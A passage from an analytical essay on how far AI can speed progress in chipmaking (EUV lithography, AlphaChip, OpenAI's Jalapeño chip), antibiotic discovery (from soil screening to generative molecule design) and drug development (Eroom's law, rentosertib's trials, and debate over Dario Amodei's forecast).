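Samsung received the first pre-production EUV machine in 2010, but phones with EUV-made chips did not go on sale until 2019. *Making EUV*, ASML's own history (Hofman, 2022), attributes much of this delay to the light source. A fab needed a 250-watt source to process 125 wafers an hour, and ASML fell far behind the schedule it had promised its customers. Even after Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion to ASML in 2012, the first products took another seven years. Chipmakers also needed one or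 two chip generations to learn to use the machines. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, had once predicted volume production in 2006, thirteen years too early.

The wait for suppliers overlapped with the engineering, so it can't be counted separately in years. ASML makes only about 15% of the machine itself and relies on some 5,000 suppliers for the rest. Some were quick. The German company Zeiss soon solved the problem of the mirrors, which ASML had expected to be the hardest part. TRUMPF's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips* describes one laser module that went from prototype to industrial product in nine months. The light source was the main holdup, and ASML eventually agreed to buy Cymer, which supplied it, to speed up the work.

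More researchers might have saved several years in the 1980s, when a few small groups did nearly all the work, and better designs might have solved the light-source problem sooner. But engineers had to build each source, run it and see how it wore out. Even if AI had supplied every good idea in 1981, the machines, masks and chemicals would still have needed many rounds of testing.

### What AI has done for chip design

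Chip design takes place almost entirely on computers, so AI could help with it sooner than with manufacturing. The best-known and most disputed early result came in 2021, when Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program trained by trial and error could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours. They reported that its layouts were at least as good as those of engineers, who might need months. Google has used the method, later named AlphaChip, to design several generations of its own AI chips.

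A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the result in 2023. In its tests, commercial software and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, often produced better layouts. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped pre-training the program on earlier chips and had used much less computing power. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because Google's chip designs are private. Google has used the program's layouts in finished chips, so they are good enough to manufacture, but they may not be better than those the best conventional software can produce.

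虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese market analysis, reports that investors already value Ricursive, a company founded by the AlphaChip team, at $4 billion. It estimates that AI is cutting chip design cycles from 18–24 months to less than a year. It identifies a lack of data as the main obstacle, since most real designs never leave the companies that made them.

The established software suppliers are selling AI agents too. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, compares products from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens and finds that all still depend on older design tools. Synopsys planned to make its Autopilot platform, a set of seven specialised agents, generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, 2026).

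OpenAI (2026) said that it and the chip company Broadcom took nine months to get Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. It said its own models sped up parts of the work. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the usual time from concept to tape-out. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. That is still very fast, but if the usual two to three years includes early planning, the saving is smaller than the nine-month figure implies.

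It isn't clear how much of the saving came from AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the effect of the models on the schedule "was very surprising to us", according to All About Circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* notes that the companies did not say how extensively they had used AI. Shan and his co-authors take the schedule as evidence that AI accelerates design, but also credit a large budget, pragmatic choices and an unusually strong team.

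OpenAI reported one specific gain, saying that AI reduced the area of two types of computing block by 8% and 10%. For those blocks, that equals three or four months of progress under Moore's law. It is also a one-off gain from designers using a process better. Jalapeño is made on a 3-nanometre process that TSMC had already developed, so the project did not bring the next node closer.

### After the design is finished

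Jalapeño also shows how long a chip takes to reach large-scale production after its design is finished. By late August 2026, nine months after tape-out, OpenAI's engineers had spent only three months working with real chips, because manufacture, packaging and delivery had taken about six. A revised version was already in the fab. OpenAI planned a first deployment by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expected production to grow slowly through 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year. On that schedule, the project takes about three and a half years from the first hires to large-scale production, and it would still have taken about two if AI had produced the whole design instantly.

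Developing a new node takes more physical work than designing a new chip. Engineers have to choose materials and process steps, run test wafers, look for defects and adjust the process until the yield, the share of chips that work, is high enough. A wafer takes about three months to pass through all the steps of a leading-edge process, so engineers who need the result of one full run before starting the next can complete only four in a year. They save time by testing a few steps separately and by running many variations at once. AI can help them choose better variations and recognise defects sooner, and chipmakers already use machine learning for both. That could reduce the number of runs, but each full run would still take longer than ten weeks, the doubling time that the research equation gave for a tenfold rise in effort.

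Fabs also take years to build. TSMC began constructing its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. The reported gains from AI in chip design do not apply to construction. Equipment may also be slow to arrive. In 2022, Hofman said ASML's biggest challenge was raising output from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60. The main difficulty was its suppliers' capacity.

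### How much smaller transistors can get

The calculation assumes that Moore's law can physically continue for thirty more years. Fifteen doublings would multiply density by about 33,000. If engineers achieved this only by shrinking transistors on a flat surface, the spacing between them would have to fall 181-fold, from about 50 nanometres to less than 0.3. Neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal are 0.24 nanometres apart, so each transistor would have room for little more than one atom.

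Problems start well before that point, because electrons leak through a barrier only a few atoms thick even when the transistor is off, which wastes power and produces heat. Even a spacing of 5 nanometres, about twenty atoms, would be a remarkable achievement. It would allow fewer than seven more doublings, or about thirteen years at the historical rate. VerWey writes that the end of Moore's law is in sight and that EUV cannot prevent it.

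Engineers can also build upwards. With transistors spaced 5 nanometres apart, they would need about 330 layers to reach the full 33,000-fold increase. Makers of flash memory already stack more than 300 layers of memory cells, but these are simple, and manufacturers can etch through many layers at once. Logic transistors switch constantly and produce much more heat, which is hard to remove from the middle of a stack. If each layer also needed its own lithography, stacking would raise density without making transistors much cheaper.

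The β of 0.2 comes from 43 years in which engineers could mostly rely on shrinking the same kind of device. It may hold for the next few doublings, but it is a poor guide to how much research it would take to replace shrinking with something else.

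## Antibiotics: a search that stopped yielding, and what AI has found

Chipmakers have not yet had to replace the method behind fifty years of progress, but the method antibiotic researchers relied on stopped yielding in the 1960s. Nothing they have tried since has worked nearly as well. Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them growing, and those in the same class share a chemical core. Bacteria that resist one member of a class often resist the others, so a new class is more useful than a new version of an old one. Since 2020 several teams have used AI to look for new classes, and their results are early evidence on whether AI can restart a search that had almost stopped.

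### Twenty good years

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by accident in 1928. In the 1940s the microbiologist Selman Waksman turned the same kind of observation into a routine. His team grew soil bacteria on plates of jelly, added a second layer containing the bacteria they wanted to kill, and looked for clear rings where nothing grew. A ring meant that the soil bacterium in the middle was releasing an antibiotic. The method was cheap and easy to repeat, and it produced streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis. *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) recounts that drug companies copied the method and found the major classes of antibiotics over the next twenty years. According to *Antibiotic Discovery*, well over 10,000 strains were screened this way from 1939 onwards.

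Stennett, Back and Race (2022), in *Derivation of a Precise and Consistent Timeline for Antibiotic Development*, dated all 38 classes then in clinical use. Researchers had discovered 6 of them before 1943. They discovered 24 between 1943 and 1962, and only these 8 in the sixty years after that:

| Class | Discovered | First used in patients |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphonates | 1969 | 1974 |
| Mupirocin | 1971 | 1985 |
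| Lipiarmycins | 1975 | 2009 |
| Carbapenems | 1976 | 1983 |
| Monobactams | 1981 | 1984 |
| Oxazolidinones | 1987 | 1999 |
| Lipopeptides | 1987 | 1999 |
| Diarylquinolines | 2005 | 2008 |

The pace of discovery fell about ninefold, from more than one new class a year to one every seven or eight years. The dates depend on what counts as a discovery. Stennett and colleagues use the first report that a compound acts against bacteria, while Lewis dates the oxazolidinones to 1955 and the diarylquinolines to 1997. The slowdown is clear under either dating, and some of the newer drugs were discovered long ago. American regulators approved the pleuromutilins for people in 2007, but they date from 1951.

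Soil screening failed because it kept returning the same compounds. If one soil strain in a hundred made a common antibiotic and one in a million made a rare one, a laboratory would find the common one about 10,000 times for each time it found the rare one. In the 1950s, a laboratory had to purify and analyse a compound to learn that it was already known. According to *High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery*, the method could also detect only fast-growing soil bacteria that survive on a plate and constantly make large amounts of antibiotic. Companies dropped soil screening and went on modifying the antibiotic classes they had.

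This differs from the gradual rise in difficulty that β describes. Corn breeders needed more research each decade for the same growth in yield, but their methods still worked. Soil screening almost stopped producing new antibiotics, although many may have remained undiscovered in bacteria that researchers could not grow. Nobody can estimate β for this slowdown without a yearly measure of the research effort.

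### Seventy screens and five leads

The next method used bacterial genomes, the first of which was published in full in 1995. Companies searched genomes for proteins that bacteria need to survive. A robot then tested hundreds of thousands of synthetic molecules from the company's collection against one such protein. This is called high-throughput screening. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007) describes how GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 of these screens over seven years.

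The screens, which ran from 1995 to 2001, produced five leads (compounds worth developing into a drug), a yield of 7%. Pfizer had a similar yield, with four leads from 62 screens, while the industry average across all diseases was 80%, according to *Addressing the challenges of antibacterial discovery and development* (Vallance, 2014). Other estimates put the gap nearer to fourfold or fivefold. *Towards new business models for R&D for novel antibiotics* (So, Gupta and colleagues, 2011), which Payne co-wrote, estimated that one antibiotic that works in a new way would take 2,066 screens, compared with 24 for the average drug in other fields. At GSK's pace of ten screens a year, 2,066 screens would take about two centuries.

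Together, the two comparisons suggest that antibacterial leads were both harder to find and less likely to become drugs. By Vallance's average, an antibacterial screen was about 11 times less likely than other screens to produce a lead. But the estimate of 2,066 screens is 86 times the usual figure, so each lead must also have been nearly 8 times less likely to become a drug. If the gap in leads was only fourfold or fivefold, a larger part of the difficulty came after a lead was found.

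Most of the trouble with leads came from the bacterial cell envelope. Lewis explains that the screens readily found molecules that blocked their target in a test tube, but most could not reach it inside a living cell. The problem is worst in Gram-negative bacteria, such as *E. coli*, which have a second, outer membrane. Small water-soluble molecules can pass through its pores, but the inner membrane is easier to cross for molecules that dissolve in fat, so a drug has to be able to get through both. Pumps that span the envelope then expel many of the molecules that get in.

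Company collections were badly suited to finding antibiotics, and screening more of the same kinds of molecules would not have solved that. Chemists had filled the collections with molecules for human diseases, often following the "rule of five", a set of limits on size, fat solubility and hydrogen bonding that helps to pick drugs that work when swallowed. Many antibiotics break those limits. The collections also favoured mammalian targets and lacked the complicated structures found in natural antibiotics, according to So and colleagues.

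A later project tried to correct both mistakes. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership, a non-profit organisation, chose most of its 48,015 compounds using newer rules for what enters and stays inside Gram-negative cells, and tested them on live, drug-resistant bacteria instead of isolated proteins. *48,015 → 0* (2024), published in AMR.Solutions, a newsletter by two antibiotic developers, reports two confirmed hits and no leads. The partnership has since tested 192,000 compounds, and 22 of its 70 projects were still running in 2024.

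A lead still has to be developed into a medicine. Antibiotics need unusually high doses, which makes side effects more likely. Vallance describes a GSK programme, begun in 1998, in which researchers first had to remove a risk to the heart and then found risks of damage to genes, liver, testicles and eyes. A fourth compound passed three months of toxicity tests, and US regulators approved it as gepotidacin in 2025, 27 years after the programme began. It belongs to a new class of antibiotics, too recent to appear in the 2022 timeline.

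### The market is a separate problem

Antibiotics also pay badly because patients take them for days or weeks instead of years, doctors hold new ones in reserve to slow resistance, and resistance shortens their useful life. One estimate, cited by So and colleagues, is that an antibiotic approved in the early 1990s would earn about $2.4 billion over its lifetime, compared with $4.2 billion for a drug for the nervous system. Many large companies left the field. Small companies that stayed could fail even after getting a drug approved. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

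Poor sales reduce research effort, and harder discovery reduces what that effort produces. Both lower the number of new antibiotic classes per decade, so the timeline alone exaggerates how much harder the search has become. But poor sales cannot explain two failures of discovery: soil screening stopped yielding in the 1960s, when companies were still investing in it, and GSK and Pfizer got few leads from each screen they ran.

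If AI made discovery cheaper, a company could break even on lower sales. But this would not have saved Achaogen, which already had a working drug and could not sell enough of it. Even if AI found ten new classes of antibiotics, the companies selling them would face the same problem unless governments or insurers paid for antibiotics in some other way.

### Training a model to recognise antibiotics

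The AI searches begin with an ordinary laboratory screen. Researchers grow bacteria in thousands of tiny wells, add a different compound to each, and record whether the bacteria still grow. *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues, 2025) used results for about 39,000 compounds against each of two species: *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, which causes gonorrhoea, and *Staphylococcus aureus*, whose drug-resistant form is MRSA.

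Researchers use these results to train a graph neural network, a program that treats a molecule as a network of atoms joined by bonds. It repeatedly passes information between neighbouring atoms, so its description of each atom includes the atom's surroundings. It then gives the whole molecule a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the molecule stops the bacteria growing. Once trained, the model can score millions of untested molecules.

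Researchers then discard molecules that similar models predict will poison human cells, and any that closely resemble a known antibiotic. The second filter largely removes the problem that ended soil screening, since a computer can compare a structure with known antibiotics before anyone makes the molecule. The researchers buy or synthesise a few of the remaining molecules and test them on bacteria.

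AI's early successes came from searching existing collections of compounds. In 2020, James Collins's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained a model on about 2,300 compounds and found halicin, a molecule that other researchers had studied for diabetes. It killed many kinds of bacteria in the laboratory but, according to AMR.Solutions, lacked other properties a drug needs. In 2023, a model trained on about 7,500 compounds chose 240 for testing against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a Gram-negative bacterium that spreads in hospitals. Nine worked, and the best was abaucin. The same year, Collins's group searched more than 12 million compounds and found a new structural class that works against Gram-positive bacteria, which have no outer membrane.

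### Designing molecules instead of finding them

Even 12 million compounds is a tiny sample. Krishnan and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, compared with about 10^11 in the largest digital libraries. They therefore used generative models to propose new structures and kept the screening model to evaluate them.

For gonorrhoea, the team began with 45.9 million chemical fragments. The model predicted that 3.8 million would be active, and 1.2 million of those passed the filters for toxicity, unwanted chemistry and novelty. After testing some existing molecules that contained the fragments, the team picked one fragment and used two generative programs to build 7.5 million molecules from it, then shortlisted 80. Chemists tried to make 27 of these and succeeded with two, one of which, NG1, worked. In mice, NG1 cut the number of gonorrhoea bacteria about a thousandfold,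 apparently by disrupting a protein that no existing drug targets.

For *S. aureus*, the fragment method first gave molecules that chemists could not make at a reasonable cost. A simplified fragment gave 16 that they could make, but only one had any effect, and it was weak. The programs did better without a starting fragment. From 29 million designs, the team obtained 22 molecules, of which six worked. The best, DN1, reduced MRSA in infected mouse skin about tenfold, a reduction similar to that from an antibiotic already in use. The paper's summary gives seven active compounds out of 24, but that count excludes the 16 from the simplified fragment. Including them brings the total to eight out of 40.

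Making the molecules was the main obstacle, as it often is with generative design. *SyntheMol-RL* (Swanson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by assembling two or three purchasable building blocks through reactions that chemists already know work. The program scores each finished molecule and uses the score to learn which kinds of block to try next. An earlier version optimised only for killing bacteria, and just two of its six potent compounds dissolved well enough for a toxicity test in animals. The new version also optimises for solubility. One of its designs, synthecin, completely stopped MRSA from growing in infected mouse wounds.

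| Search | Molecules generated or within reach | Made and tested | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonorrhoea, from a fragment (NG1), 2025 | 7.5 million | 2 | 1 |
| *S. aureus*, from a simplified fragment, 2025 | 18 million | 16 | 1, weakly |
| *S. aureus*, no fragment (DN1), 2025 | 29 million | 22 | 6 |
| *A. baumannii*, from building blocks, earlier SyntheMol | 30 billion | 58 | 6 |
| *S. aureus*, from building blocks (synthecin), 2026 | 46 billion | 79 | 13 |

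None of these compounds is known to have entered a human trial. In September 2025, the MIT group and the non-profit Phare Bio were still improving the best candidates from the gonorrhoea and MRSA work before any test in people, according to AIhub's *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* (2025).

AI has also designed phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In October 2026 the start-up Radical Numerics (2026) announced that doctors had given a patient phages designed by its Omnii-1 model. Bender's *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (2026) reports that the patient was infected with an *E. coli* strain that had resisted antibiotics and the available phages. A phage injects its genes through the bacterial envelope, so it avoids the entry problem that stops most small molecules. The designed phages eliminated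 the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed whether the patient improved. A treatment tailored to one person's infection also does not replace a drug that a doctor can prescribe before knowing the exact strain.

### One stage got easier

The thousands-fold gap between 13 active compounds out of 79 and two out of 48,015 overstates how much AI has improved the search, because the larger screen was against drug-resistant Gram-negative bacteria, and *S. aureus* is a much easier target. When Swanson and colleagues screened 10,658 compounds to train their model, 1,137 of them, or 11%, already slowed the growth of *S. aureus*. The model did add something, since its 13 compounds passed a stricter test of potency and seven of them were also unlike known antibiotics. A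 fairer comparison is with the other methods the team tested. The earlier SyntheMol produced no potent compounds against *S. aureus*, and conventional AI screening produced two.

The Gram-negative barrier mostly remains. Of the six designs that worked against *S. aureus*, four also worked against gonorrhoea, which is Gram-negative, but none stopped any other Gram-negative species in the tests. Three of them could kill *E. coli* once researchers had weakened its outer membrane or disabled its pumps, so the molecules were lethal enough but could not enter the intact cell or stay inside it. The earlier SyntheMol compounds are better evidence that AI can help against Gram-negative bacteria, since six of 58 were potent against one such species, *A. baumannii*, though most of them dissolved poorly.

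Better predictions of entry will need better data. SCI's *Supercomputers vs superbugs* (2025) reports that GSK and the Fleming Initiative, a research partnership in London, are using automated laboratories to measure a wide range of molecules in Gram-negative bacteria, and will train a model on the results. This is sensible, but the model can learn only as fast as the laboratories produce measurements.

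The mouse experiments also did not test for many of the problems that made earlier leads fail, because the researchers applied NG1 and DN1 directly to the infected tissue. A drug for pneumonia or blood poisoning must reach a high concentration throughout the body without harming the patient, a problem GSK's chemists spent years on. Models that predict damage to human cells or poor solubility can rule out some bad candidates earlier, but they cannot yet predict the full range of side effects that stopped GSK's compounds.

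It is too early to count the lack of trials as a failure. According to Stennett and colleagues' dates, two-thirds of the antibiotic classes from 1943 to 1962 reached patients within three years of discovery, but four of the eight later classes took twelve years or more. NG1 and DN1 became public only in 2025.

The evidence so far indicates that AI has greatly improved one stage, finding new molecules that kill bacteria in a dish, and made a modest start on the next. Suppose AI raised the yield of leads to Vallance's industry average and changed nothing afterwards. A new antibiotic would then take the equivalent of about 185 of GSK's screens instead of 2,066, an elevenfold gain but still nearly eight times the 24 needed for other drugs. Turning leads into safe medicines would be the weak link, so a further tenfold improvement in finding molecules would add little unless AI also made that step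 more reliable.

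## New medicines: the years spent testing in people

Antibiotics are unusually hard to find and to sell, but every kind of drug has to go through trials in people. These trials usually take longer than finding the drug, and about nine in ten drugs that enter them fail. AI has already sped up the search for new drugs, but how much sooner patients benefit depends on whether it can also shorten the trials or at least lower the failure rate.

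### A hundredfold fall, then a plateau

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three co-authors reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, from Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell notes in a later essay for the OECD that the number had fallen roughly a hundredfold by 2010. Over the same period, some of the main tools of drug research had improved about as fast as computer chips, and DNA sequencing even faster.

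In an interview with Pablo Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell reviewed the four causes he had proposed earlier. A new drug has to beat every existing one, many of which are now cheap, a problem he calls "better than the Beatles". Regulators have demanded more evidence since 1962, when Congress tightened the law after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects. Drug research was very profitable until about 2000, so companies got used to answering problems with more money and staff. Researchers also overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances of working in people.

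Drugs developed with AI would still face the Beatles problem, since each good drug raises the standard for the next. Overspending makes past research look less productive than it could have been, but it doesn't make the next drug harder to find. Misplaced faith in new tools is the most worrying of these causes, because AI is also a new tool and the earlier ones did not stop the decline.

The decline stopped around 2010. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, note the irony that the 2012 paper's data ended in the year the trend seems to have turned. Scannell also co-wrote a paper on the turn, *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020). He told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since then. Researchers who see a recovery credit human genetics, trials in smaller and better-chosen groups of patients, and companies being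 more willing to drop weak projects.

Bloom and colleagues used wages to measure research effort and found a similar pattern. Between 1970 and 2014, the industry's effort rose ninefold. Drug approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007, or about 6.5% a year, then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold fall over the whole period. They did not calculate β, because they counted drugs rather than measuring percentage growth in a technology level.

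Counting drugs gives a minor painkiller the same weight as a cure for leukaemia, so the economists also measured years of life saved from particular diseases. Because they had no spending figures for each disease, they used the number of scientific publications as a proxy for research effort, counting first all publications and then only those they could identify as clinical trials.

| Disease and period | Rise in publications | Fall in years saved per publication | Rise in trials | Fall in years saved per trial |
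|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24-fold | 25-fold |

Years of life saved per published cancer trial rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one by 2006.

Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024), in *Counting Clinical Trials*, challenge these trial counts. They trained a language model to identify publications that report a trial of a medicine in people from their abstracts, and found about 150,000 from 2010 to 2022, with hardly any change in the yearly number. A keyword search of the kind Bloom and colleagues used shows a sharp rise over those years, but only because it also picks up reviews and other articles that discuss trials without reporting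 one. Durvasula and colleagues also doubt simple publication counts, because a growing share of articles only summarise earlier work.

The criticism weakens the whole table, especially the two right-hand columns. It weakens Eroom's law much less, since the law is based on spending and the new census begins in 2010, just as the long decline ends. For the years since then, the census is consistent with Scannell's finding that productivity has been flat.

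### From a molecule to a medicine

A drug programme usually starts with a target, often a protein, that researchers hope to block or activate. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated that it takes about four and a half years to get from a target to a molecule worth developing, and another year to test its safety in animals. Trials in people follow in three phases. In phase 1, researchers look for side effects in a few dozen people, most of them healthy. In phase 2, they give the drug to patients, often a hundred or more, to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

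The times and success rates below come from a 2021 report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, which covers programmes between 2011 and 2020. The costs are averages in 2013 dollars from a 2016 study by the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues.

| Stage | Average time | Cost per drug tested | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | $25 million | 52% |
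| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | $59 million | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | $255 million | 58% |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | not estimated | 91% |

Together the four stages take 10.5 years, and 7.9% of the drugs that start Phase 1 reach patients. Phase 2 eliminates the largest share of the drugs that enter it because it is usually the first test of whether a drug helps people who have the disease. The cost figures are the least certain. DiMasi's team used confidential records from a limited set of companies, and Durvasula and colleagues note that economists have argued about such estimates since the first ones were published.

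### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Suppose a drug programme takes 12 years, 8 of which are trials and review. If AI did the other 4 years' work ten times as fast, the programme would take 8.4 years. If AI did that work instantly, the programme would still take 8 years, so speeding up the work before the trials can save at most a third of the total time.

Most programmes fail, however, and researchers may then have to start again. If companies start ten drugs for a disease at the same time, each with a 10% chance of success, at least one succeeds 65% of the time. If they start another ten only after all of the previous ten fail, patients wait an average of 18.4 years for a treatment. Instant discovery would reduce the wait to 12.3 years. Raising each drug's chance of success to 30% without speeding up discovery would reduce it by the same amount, and doing both would reduce it to 8.2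 years.

The example is too pessimistic because real companies don't wait for every rival to fail. But it also treats the ten drugs as independent, and drugs for one disease often depend on the same theory of its cause. If that theory is wrong, the drugs that depend on it will all fail, and a better theory would help more than faster chemistry.

Fewer failures also save money. By the figures in the table, trials cost about $1.2 billion for each drug approved, most of it spent on drugs that fail. Doubling the success rate in Phase 2 would cut that to about $840 million. If no drug ever failed, the cost would still be about $340 million, because each successful drug has to go through three trials. The same trial budget could therefore produce at most 3.5 times as many drugs, unless the trials got smaller or shorter.

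### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows where AI has saved time so far. The disease scars the lungs, usually gets worse over time and has no known cause. Software from the company Insilico Medicine identified the drug's target, a protein called TNIK that no approved drug had been designed to block. Other software proposed molecules to block it.

| Stage | Rentosertib | Typical time |
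|---|---|---|
| From target to chosen molecule | 1.5 years, to February 2021 | 4.5 years |
| From chosen molecule to Phase 1 | 1 year, to February 2022 | 1 year |
| From Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 1.3 years, to June 2023 | 2.3 years |
| From Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 3.2 years, to September 2026 | 3.6 years |
| From Phase 3 to approval | 3 to 4 years expected | 4.6 years |

*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) announced the drug's last trial in July. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the first dose in September and the lead investigator's hope of approval in three to four years. If approval comes then, the whole programme will have taken 10 or 11 years instead of about 16.

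About three of those years come from using AI to choose the molecule faster. The rest come from trials that moved faster than average, and it isn't clear that AI contributed much to their speed. The average includes diseases that are slower to study, and a company with a single leading drug has a strong reason to hurry.

The Phase 2 trial gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while patients on the placebo lost 20. That is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the margins of error overlapped. 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) describes the Phase 3 trial, which will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines. Finding these patients will take 47 Chinese hospitals, with about seven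 patients at each.

Treating patients took up little of the 3.2 years between the start of Phase 2 and the start of Phase 3. Insilico announced the first results in November 2024 and did not dose a Phase 3 patient until 22 months later. It spent some of that time on analysis and drug manufacture, and some on raising money and agreeing on a trial design with regulators. This delay would have occurred even with better molecules, though better organisation might have shortened it considerably.

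### Success rates so far

One drug is weak evidence of whether AI picks better ones. The most widely cited count, which Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published in 2024, covers trials that had finished by the end of 2023. Of 24 drugs that AI had helped discover, 21 succeeded in Phase 1, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, 4 out of 10 succeeded. If the true success rate were the ordinary 29%, a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in three.

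The Phase 1 result is plausible, since AI models can learn from a lot of data on which molecules are toxic or fail to dissolve. Companies may also have chosen well-understood targets for their first AI drugs, in which case some of the drugs' apparent safety would come from that choice rather than from AI. If the Phase 1 rate held and nothing else changed, 13% of drugs entering trials would reach patients instead of 7.9%. Spending on trials per approved drug would fall by only about 11%, because more drugs would reach the expensive later phases and fail there.

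Phase 2 is the better test of whether AI can identify what drives a disease, but ten drugs are too few to judge by. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will be informative because AI chose both its target and its molecule, though the trial will cover only one drug.

### Amodei's forecast

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei is a former biologist and the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The 5 to 10 years start once there is AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies that can both analyse data and direct laboratory work.

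Amodei estimates that about one major advance a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it this way. Amodei thinks clever enough researchers could make many more such discoveries, since the same few people make them repeatedly, often on small budgets. He argues that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue them at the same time and make them at least ten times as fast.

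He accepts that steps which must happen in sequence limit the speed of research, because cells and animals take time to grow, and he doesn't expect a hundred years of progress in one year.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge study to distinguish such a small benefit from chance and weigh it against side effects. A drug that works very well should get through trials much faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. He suggests the process could take about a year from start to finish, with many drugs in trials at once and only a few attempts needed for each.

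Drugs with larger effects can be tested in smaller trials, because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 256 patients in each group to detect a benefit a quarter as large as the typical variation between patients, but only about 16 to detect a benefit four times that size.

But a strong drug doesn't shorten every part of testing. Ruling out a side effect that harms one patient in a thousand, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 patients with no cases, however well the drug works. Doctors may accept that risk for a fatal cancer but not for high blood pressure. The disease also affects how long each patient has to be watched. A year-long trial like rentosertib's would take up Amodei's whole year by itself, unless the drug was so strong that 12 weeks would be enough.

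The forecast for treatments depends heavily on this estimate. At the present average of 10.5 years, a drug that entered its first trial on the first day of Amodei's decade would reach patients after the decade had ended. If trials took four years, there would be time for two successive attempts, or for many if they took one year. His forecast for discoveries could come true even at the present pace of trials, but most of the cures would then arrive in the following decade.

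### Replies to Amodei

Amodei repeated the one-year figure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, answers that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. Rentosertib's 22-month wait between trials is one example. A more effective drug would reduce some of these delays because investors and patients would be keener, but hospitals would still have to agree contracts and regulators would still have to read the results. Amodei concedes that trials involve needless bureaucracy and hopes AI will help to reform them, which is possible but depends more on governments than on biology.

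Scannell doubts that AI will produce much better drugs in the first place. Nearly all of the 90% of drugs that fail in people had worked in mice or cells, so the animal and laboratory models gave misleading results. He calculates that raising the correlation between results in a model and results in patients by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times more molecules. He told Lubroth that AI "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second" if the data come from poor models.

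Amodei would reply that he has in mind AI that invents better models, not just AI that analyses data from existing ones. Scannell partly agrees, since he is enthusiastic about companies that start with good human data and then use AI to get more out of it. They disagree about why good models are scarce. Scannell blames incentives as much as difficulty. A company that pays for a better model reveals its target when it publishes early trial results, and competitors can then copy the target without paying for the model. Academics gain more from an exciting result than from years of checking whether a mouse responds to drugs as people do. AI could do that checking cheaply, but this wouldn't stop competitors from copying targets.

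Researchers would also have to check that a new model was better. One way that needs no new trials is to test whether it correctly sorts old drugs into those that worked in people and those that didn't. That should work reasonably well for infections or high blood pressure, where many drugs have worked and many have failed. It would work badly for Alzheimer's disease, where nearly everything has failed and a model has few successes to learn from. For diseases like that, the best information would still come from trials, which take years.

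### Treatments for ageing

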